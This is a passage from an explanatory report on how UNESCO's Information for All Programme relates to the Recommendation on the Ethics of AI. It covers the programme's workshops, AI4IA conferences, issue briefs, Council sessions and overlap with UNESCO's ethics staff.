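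UNESCO staff outside the working group also promoted the Recommendation. In May 2022, colleagues of Hu's in the Communication and Information Sector organised a plenary session on AI at UNESCO's annual conference on press freedom. The session presented the Recommendation as a way to address digital threats to freedom of expression. This is further evidence that IFAP's sector did not leave the Recommendation entirely to the ethics staff.

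### The generative AI workshop of October 2023

The Ethics Working Group's most prominent event was a 90-minute round table on 12 October 2023 at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy. Yves Poullet, the group's chair, organised it with his colleague Noémi Bontridder and Hu. The Internet Governance Forum's *Generative AI systems facing UNESCO AI Ethics Recommendation* (2023) lists their three policy questions: how public and private governance of generative AI models should fit together, how to avoid damaging competition between regional approaches, and whether the world needed a moratorium.

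Gabriela Ramos, the head of the Social and Human Sciences Sector, gave the opening remarks. She introduced the Recommendation, the impact assessment tool, and a UNESCO report that compared ChatGPT with the Recommendation's provisions. Doaa Abu Elyounes, from the bioethics and science-ethics section, spoke later from the floor. So the ethics staff took IFAP's event seriously enough to send their most senior official. But Ramos was presenting existing tools, and nothing in the session report indicates that she offered the working group a part in using them.

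Changfeng Chen, a Chinese journalism professor and member of the group, discussed regulation in terms of "cultural lag", the idea that laws and values change more slowly than technology. Chen wanted cautious regulation because even the engineers could not fully explain or predict their systems. Chen thought a moratorium seemed drastic and was unlikely to work for long, and that a single global model of regulation would be ideal but slow to arrive. Meanwhile, China had issued its own rules that July, which require providers to use lawful data, respect intellectual property and prevent harmful content.

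Verhulst saw broad agreement on principles among the Recommendation, European texts and the American Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He favoured notice and explainability over a complete regulatory system. He pointed out that American states and cities were more active than the federal government, and liked this because local rules can reflect local differences and let citizens take part.

The audience was less willing to wait. Omor Faruque, a 17-year-old from Bangladesh who had founded a children's organisation, proposed a public register of foundation models and asked the panel to consider a moratorium until children had proper safeguards. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, said that children were already using the tools but research on how the tools affect their development would take years, so governments would have to protect children before that research was finished.

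The second half dealt with languages and inequality, which are closer to IFAP's usual work. Fabio Senne pointed out that Brazil has more than 200 indigenous languages as well as Portuguese, and that unequal internet access affects whose data goes into a model. Early adopters of a new tool also tend to gain the most from it. Siva Prasad Rambhatla, who had helped organise the Hyderabad workshop, argued that companies neglect people who bring them no profit. He wanted national and international authorities to pay for local solutions.

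His argument shaped the final call to action. In it, the organisers treated the Recommendation as proof that the world agrees on ethical values, and concluded that the next step is "local, inclusive and accountable implementation". They wanted international organisations and large technology companies to fund this. They also called for mandatory monitoring of AI systems, public debates that include young people, more accountability for users, and regulations that require open data and common standards. The conclusions do not mention the moratorium, which was one of the organisers' three opening questions.

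This is a thin plan for implementation. It assigns no tasks to the working group, IFAP's Council or the national IFAP committees, although the national committees would be natural candidates for local work. It also calls for money from the same companies whose dominance it would have regulators limit. Some funding of this kind already existed, since the European Commission had signed its €4 million agreement with UNESCO less than four months earlier.

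Marielza Oliveira of UNESCO closed the session by thanking the working group and making recommendations for IFAP's and UNESCO's future work. The organisers had described the workshop as one in a series across several regions and had mentioned a possible academic publication.

### The Strategic Plan and the statutes

IFAP could have defined its role more precisely in its Strategic Plan for 2023–2029, which keeps information ethics among the six priorities. The passage from the plan's conclusion reproduced in UNESCO's *Information For All Programme (IFAP)* (2023) commits the programme to speeding up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. It also ties IFAP's initiatives to the process that began with the World Summit on the Information Society, and promises to "enhance cooperation on its six priority areas with all relevant stakeholders".

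These closing commitments allow IFAP to work on the Recommendation but do not require it to. Information ethics covers AI, and the stakeholders could include the Social and Human Sciences Sector. But the passage sets no target for judging whether IFAP had done enough on AI ethics. The reference to the summit does not commit IFAP to this work either, because by 2023 the ethics staff were running the session on the summit's ethics action line.

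IFAP promoted the plan itself at a 2023 conference on electronic government, where it organised a workshop on evidence-based policy in Latin America with the Brazilian research centre Cetic.br. According to ICEGOV's *Enhancing capacity to implement evidence-based assessment and policy improvement in Latin America* (2023), the workshop aimed to make governments and communities aware of the value of information for development policy. This is IFAP's traditional work, and AI ethics was competing with it and other priorities within a small programme.

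IFAP's statutes came up for amendment the same year. JNC-UNESCO's *IFAP meetings, 13-14 November 2023* (2023) gives the timetable at the General Conference. Green, a vice-chair of IFAP, had two minutes on 13 November to report on the programme's implementation and three minutes the next day for the amendments. The notice does not describe the changes or their outcome, so it does not show whether IFAP gained a formal mandate on AI. If it did, the mandate had no visible effect on UNESCO's 20-year report, which left IFAP out of its account of ethics work just over a year later.

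## The division of labour in 2025 and 2026

The Social and Human Sciences Sector is now responsible for the Recommendation and the tools for applying it. IFAP works mainly on access to information. Its experts often discuss AI in that context but seldom cite the Recommendation, and its officials have recently presented the programme as a way to carry out other global agreements.

### The 13th Council and the Manual of Operations

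IFAP's Intergovernmental Council met at UNESCO's headquarters on 23 and 24 April 2025, according to the timetable in UNESCO's *13th session of the Intergovernmental Council for the Information for All Programme* (2025). The council endorsed a Manual of Operations, which Digital Watch describes as a guide to reviving the national IFAP committees and turning the programme's aims into national policy and local projects. The manual also contains a procedure for nominating people to the working groups, and UNESCO has since asked Member States for nominations.

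The nominations could change the Ethics Working Group, whose members have mostly been academics drawing on their own universities and networks, though governments might nominate the same academics. New nominees might be closer to the ministries that would have to apply the Recommendation, but also more reluctant to criticise them.

On the second day the Council unanimously endorsed an updated School Library Manifesto, which UNESCO shares with IFLA. *Updated IFLA-UNESCO School Library Manifesto Endorsed by the UNESCO Information for All* (2025), an IFLA news item reposted on the blog Stephen's Lighthouse, adds that the General Conference had endorsed the original in 1999. The Council cannot set UNESCO standards, but it can give governments' backing to guidance that others have drafted. It could do the same, at very little cost, for a guide to the Recommendation's paragraphs on access to information.

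The session also gave outside organisations access to other parts of UNESCO. The International Publishers Association presented its work on copyright and accessibility, and its representative met officials from other UNESCO sectors outside the formal proceedings.

The Council will next meet on 20 and 21 May 2027, more than two years after its last session, according to UNESCO's *14th session of the Intergovernmental Council for the Information for All Programme*. Until then, the Bureau and the secretariat run the programme. The Bureau was due to hold its 35th meeting on 17 June 2026, but no decisions from it have been found.

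### The agreements IFAP cites

IFAP turned 25 in 2026, and on 20 May it briefed more than 80 delegates on its priorities. Its chair, Ambassador Salih Abdullah, called the anniversary a chance to strengthen IFAP as a global platform for policy dialogue and standard-setting. Standard-setting is an ambitious goal for IFAP because it has to send any standard to the General Conference.

IFAP's Secretary, Guilherme Canela De Souza Godoi, thought IFAP was well placed to guide Member States as they adjust to the Global Digital Compact and WSIS+20. The Compact is a UN agreement on digital policy that world leaders endorsed in 2024. WSIS+20 is the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. It ended with an outcome document that makes the Internet Governance Forum permanent and renews commitments to close digital divides, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20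 outcome document*.

Digital Watch's account of the briefing does not mention the Recommendation. That alone would mean little, because a short news item leaves out most of a meeting. But IFAP had cited the same agreements, and left out the Recommendation, the previous summer. *Harnessing digital public goods and fostering digital cooperation* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, is the programme entry for a 45-minute session IFAP held at the summit's annual forum on 8 July 2025. In it, IFAP presents its Strategic Plan as aligned with the Compact and says its support for Member States in its six priorities helps carry the Compact out. The plan starts in 2023, a year before the Compact, so IFAP must have worked out the alignment afterwards. It could have done the same for the Recommendation, which is older than the plan.

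UNESCO's outcome document of the same name (2025) does not mention the Recommendation either. Most of it concerns libraries, internet connections and the lack of separate data on women and poorer groups. It mentions AI mainly in connection with an Australian platform where Indigenous communities build and manage datasets of their own languages.

IFAP probably has practical reasons for preferring the Compact. The Compact covers open data, open-source software and open AI models, so it suits an access-to-information programme better than the Recommendation, which also deals with care robots and labour markets. In addition, UNESCO's ethics staff already run the main programme for applying the Recommendation, while no other part of UNESCO has that role for the Compact.

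IFAP still works on ethics. It listed Action Line C10, the summit's ethics mandate, among six action lines for the July session. That session built on an event about AI, accessibility and "human-centered digital futures" that IFAP's Ethics and Accessibility Working Groups convened together on 11 February 2025.

### The issue briefs

IFAP's secretariat has also started a series of issue briefs, short papers meant to help governments write information policies and prepare for new technologies. The Accessibility Working Group wrote UNESCO's *Global Challenges for Information Accessibility*, which gives policymakers eight principles, including universal design, transparency and "meaningful connectivity".

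In Brazil, 84% of people used the internet in 2023, but only 22% were meaningfully connected when researchers accounted for quality, cost and context of use. An AI system for government services would reach far fewer than 84% of Brazilians. Colombia has sent more than 2.6 million computers to rural schools since 2010, and it also trains the teachers and recycles the equipment.

The brief takes its framework from the ROAM principles. It advises governments to consider eight documents, including the Recommendation, when they write national frameworks, and cites the Recommendation for data policy because of its privacy safeguards. This use is reasonable but odd for a brief on accessibility, because the passages closest to the group's subject, paragraphs 112 and 113, belong to a different policy area.

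Even so, the brief is one of the few places where IFAP presents the Recommendation to governments as something to use in drafting policy, and so promotes it to the people who could implement it.

### The AI4IA conferences

IFAP's largest regular activity on AI is Artificial Intelligence for Information Accessibility (AI4IA), an online conference that the Accessibility Working Group holds every 28 September, the International Day for Universal Access to Information. The 2023 conference was the fourth, so the series presumably began in 2020, before the Recommendation existed.

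Cordel Green chairs the working group and heads the Broadcasting Commission of Jamaica, one of the conference's organisers. The University of Alberta in Canada is another regular partner, and UNESCO's offices for the Caribbean and Southern Africa support the conference. Speakers record their talks in advance, and participants watch the talks when they like and meet the speakers in a virtual venue. In 2023 the organisers captioned every recording and provided volunteers to help people with special needs or little technical experience, according to UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence for Information Accessibility (AI4IA) Conference Report 2023* (2023).

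More than 75 people presented at that year's conference, on topics well beyond access to information. These included war, neurotechnology and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. One speaker, Tugba Yoldas, argued against giving AI systems broad, flexible goals or human-like motivations for now.

*AI4IA Conference Report 2025* (Souza Meyerholz and Klazar, 2025) describes a slightly smaller event, with over 60 speakers and three themes: trust, barriers to communication, and AI as a social system. Its findings are mostly conclusions from discussion. Participants thought AI could include more people or exclude them, depending on how governments and companies manage it. They wanted more AI literacy, more languages and a larger role for poorer countries.

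In one talk, Augustine Farinola presented an analysis of 1,191 entries in a database of AI incidents and concluded that most of the failures were "signals without truth". On this view, a language model's output does not count as information until a person has checked it. That is a problem for the conference's theme of using AI to widen access to information, because a chatbot that answers everybody in their own language may only give more people output that they need to check. Other speakers showed tools with a narrower purpose, including a machine-learning dictionary of Peruvian Sign Language and spell checkers that IBM and the University of São Paulo had developed with Indigenous communities in the Amazon.

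These projects are close to what the Recommendation calls for in its paragraphs on endangered languages and access to information. But the 2025 report mentions the Recommendation only once, in the summary of a talk by Lwandle Simelane for Eswatini's national commission for UNESCO. Simelane cited it in arguing for AI in more languages and for training that would let African countries contribute to AI as well as use it.

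The omission is most noticeable in the report's recommendations. One of the seven sets calls for research collaboration that could support "shared ethical and governance frameworks". UNESCO's Member States had adopted such a framework four years earlier. The compilers may have thought it too obvious to mention or had more detailed frameworks in mind. An official who read only these recommendations would not learn that UNESCO had a text on AI ethics or tools for applying it.

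Around the main conference, partners held eight regional events by the compilers' count, or nine by Green's. The events varied widely. At the Canadian one, about 60 people, in person and online, heard four academics discuss AI in administration. In India, children performed a classical dance first to human music and then to music generated by AI.

The Jamaican event had by far the largest audience. About 1,898 older people took part through public libraries and online. They role-played how to respond to a fraudulent emergency call and learned to check a picture with a reverse image search. More than 94% of those who gave feedback said they would attend a similar event, although some libraries were overcrowded and a power problem delayed the start. The event came closer to implementing the Recommendation than most of IFAP's work on AI, because the Recommendation asks states to invest in media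 and information literacy and a public regulator, Jamaica's Broadcasting Commission, was teaching it. But the Commission might well have done so without the Recommendation.

The seventh conference, in September 2026, lasted three hours and drew 485 viewers and attendees from 105 countries and territories, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Whose AI future?* (2026). That is a wide reach for a volunteer-run event, though it averages fewer than five people per country or territory. The Jamaican libraries had reached almost four times as many people the year before.

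### AI4IA and the Global Forum

The ethics staff have their own regular event, UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, hosted by Bangkok in 2025 and Riyadh in 2026. The two series have similar titles but different purposes. The Global Forum exists because of the Recommendation, and the staff launched their two assessment tools at the first one. A government can leave the forum with a method to apply and a UNESCO team to help.

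AI4IA produces recorded talks and a report, neither of which is binding. Contributors to the 2025 report wrote in a personal capacity, and the 2023 report carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of UNESCO or the working group. This gives speakers more freedom, and a student or a blind journalist can take part as easily as a minister, but no government has to respond to what they propose.

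UNESCO's regional offices connect the two kinds of work more than headquarters does. A small office that deals with one government on all of UNESCO's business has little reason to keep the sectors apart. At AI4IA in 2023, Anna Paolini, director of the Caribbean office, reported that UNESCO was helping two Eastern Caribbean states implement the Recommendation, and her counterpart for Southern Africa mentioned UNESCO's AI ethics forum in Namibia. In 2025 the Southern African office hosted the Zimbabwean AI4IA event.

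### Overlap in UNESCO's AI projects

AI work also overlaps elsewhere in the UN. The UN's survey of its AI work in 2024 covers 729 projects by 53 bodies, according to the survey's catalogue entry, ITU's *UN Activities on AI Report 2024* (2024). The full text, ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024), includes at least 30 numbered projects from UNESCO alone, involving several of its sectors.

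The Social and Human Sciences Sector runs Women4EthicalAI, a network of experts that helps governments and companies involve more women in designing and using AI. Its members also work on the Recommendation's other policy areas, including communication and information, so the ethics staff have a project in IFAP's field. IFAP also works on women and technology, but its July 2025 session dealt with whether women have affordable connections, suitable devices and the skills to use them. A government would need both kinds of advice, and getting them from two offices would be little disadvantage.

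The networks also have people in common. Tendai Zengeni, a lecturer at Africa University and member of Women4EthicalAI, spoke at AI4IA's Zimbabwean event in 2025 about teaching AI ethics based on African values such as Ubuntu.

The Communication and Information Sector's projects include a handbook for journalists on reporting about AI. Trainers have used it with 300 journalists in Tanzania and, in partnership with the African Union, with journalists from 49 countries. ITU credits this use partly to projects funded by IFAP's sister programme, the International Programme for the Development of Communication. That programme, which has money to give out, again helped take one of the sector's products into individual countries.

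UNESCO's 2024 framework for culture and arts education also calls for the ethical use of AI, so merging IFAP's work with that of the ethics staff would remove only part of the overlap.

### Quantum technology

Quantum technology could follow the same path at UNESCO as AI. IFAP already has an issue brief on it, *Human Rights Centred Global Governance of Quantum Technology*, which the accessibility brief recommends to policymakers alongside the Recommendation. In mid-2025 Hu, who works on IFAP's secretariat, was also co-writing a study on governing the technology responsibly.

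Hu was the lead author of the 2019 ROAM study that the Recommendation's drafters drew on. At the time she was leading the sector's work on the ROAM indicators. She joined IFAP's secretariat in 2021, after the experts had written their draft.

COMEST has at least as good a claim to quantum ethics as IFAP, since part of its job is to spot early signs of risk. If it studies quantum technology as it studied AI, UNESCO will have two sets of advice on the subject, IFAP's based on human rights and access to information and COMEST's based on the ethics of science. That need not be wasteful, since the drafters of the AI Recommendation used both COMEST's study and the ROAM study. Unlike with AI, IFAP would have a text of its own to offer.

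### Is the overlap wasteful?

The argument against overlap is mainly about money. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* reports that speakers at the Board's 222nd session repeatedly wanted resources to go to core mandates, such as education, heritage and freedom of expression. Some also stressed the growing importance of AI ethics. The speakers were not discussing IFAP, but their reasoning could be used against it, since UNESCO could give any extra money for AI ethics to the staff who already have tools and agreements with governments.

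IFAP's work on AI probably costs little, because universities and volunteers do a large share of it. Closing AI4IA would not pay for many Readiness Assessments. Confusion is a more serious problem. IFAP's audiences hear general calls for ethical AI, often without learning that UNESCO has an agreed text and a method for applying it, and a ministry could end up dealing with two UNESCO teams that do not mention each other's work.

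IFAP's officials argue instead that the programme reaches places and people others miss. Canela emphasises its role in guiding Member States. Green argues that the global debate on AI has to start from how communities live, and points to the regional events as a way of doing this. In its favourable commentary on the 2026 briefing, Digital Watch suggests that stronger national participation in IFAP could help countries turn global digital policy into practical projects.

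Canela and Green both speak for the programme they help to run, but some evidence supports them. A forum for ministers would be unlikely to reach Jamaica's older library users. Libraries also give IFAP a channel that the assessments do not have. IFLA counts 2.8 million libraries worldwide, with 1.6 million staff, and has prepared a brief with IFAP that makes 56 recommendations on using them for digital inclusion. If a small fraction of those libraries taught people how to question an AI system, they would reach more of the public than expert webinars.

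IFAP's claim to reach states is weaker, because it depends on the national committees, many of which seem to be inactive. Dozens of governments, meanwhile, already use the ethics staff's assessments. Although IFAP is an intergovernmental programme, its advantage for now is with librarians, teachers and the general public more than with governments.

The new Director-General, Khaled El-Enany of Egypt, could settle some of this without waiting for the Council to meet in 2027. The General Conference elected him with 172 of 174 votes, and he was due to take over from Audrey Azoulay on 15 November 2025, according to IFACCA's *Khaled El-Enany elected Director-General of UNESCO* (2025). As head of the staff of both sectors, he could ask the ethics staff to bring national IFAP committees into the Readiness Assessments, or ask IFAP's secretariat to put the Recommendation on AI4IA's programme.
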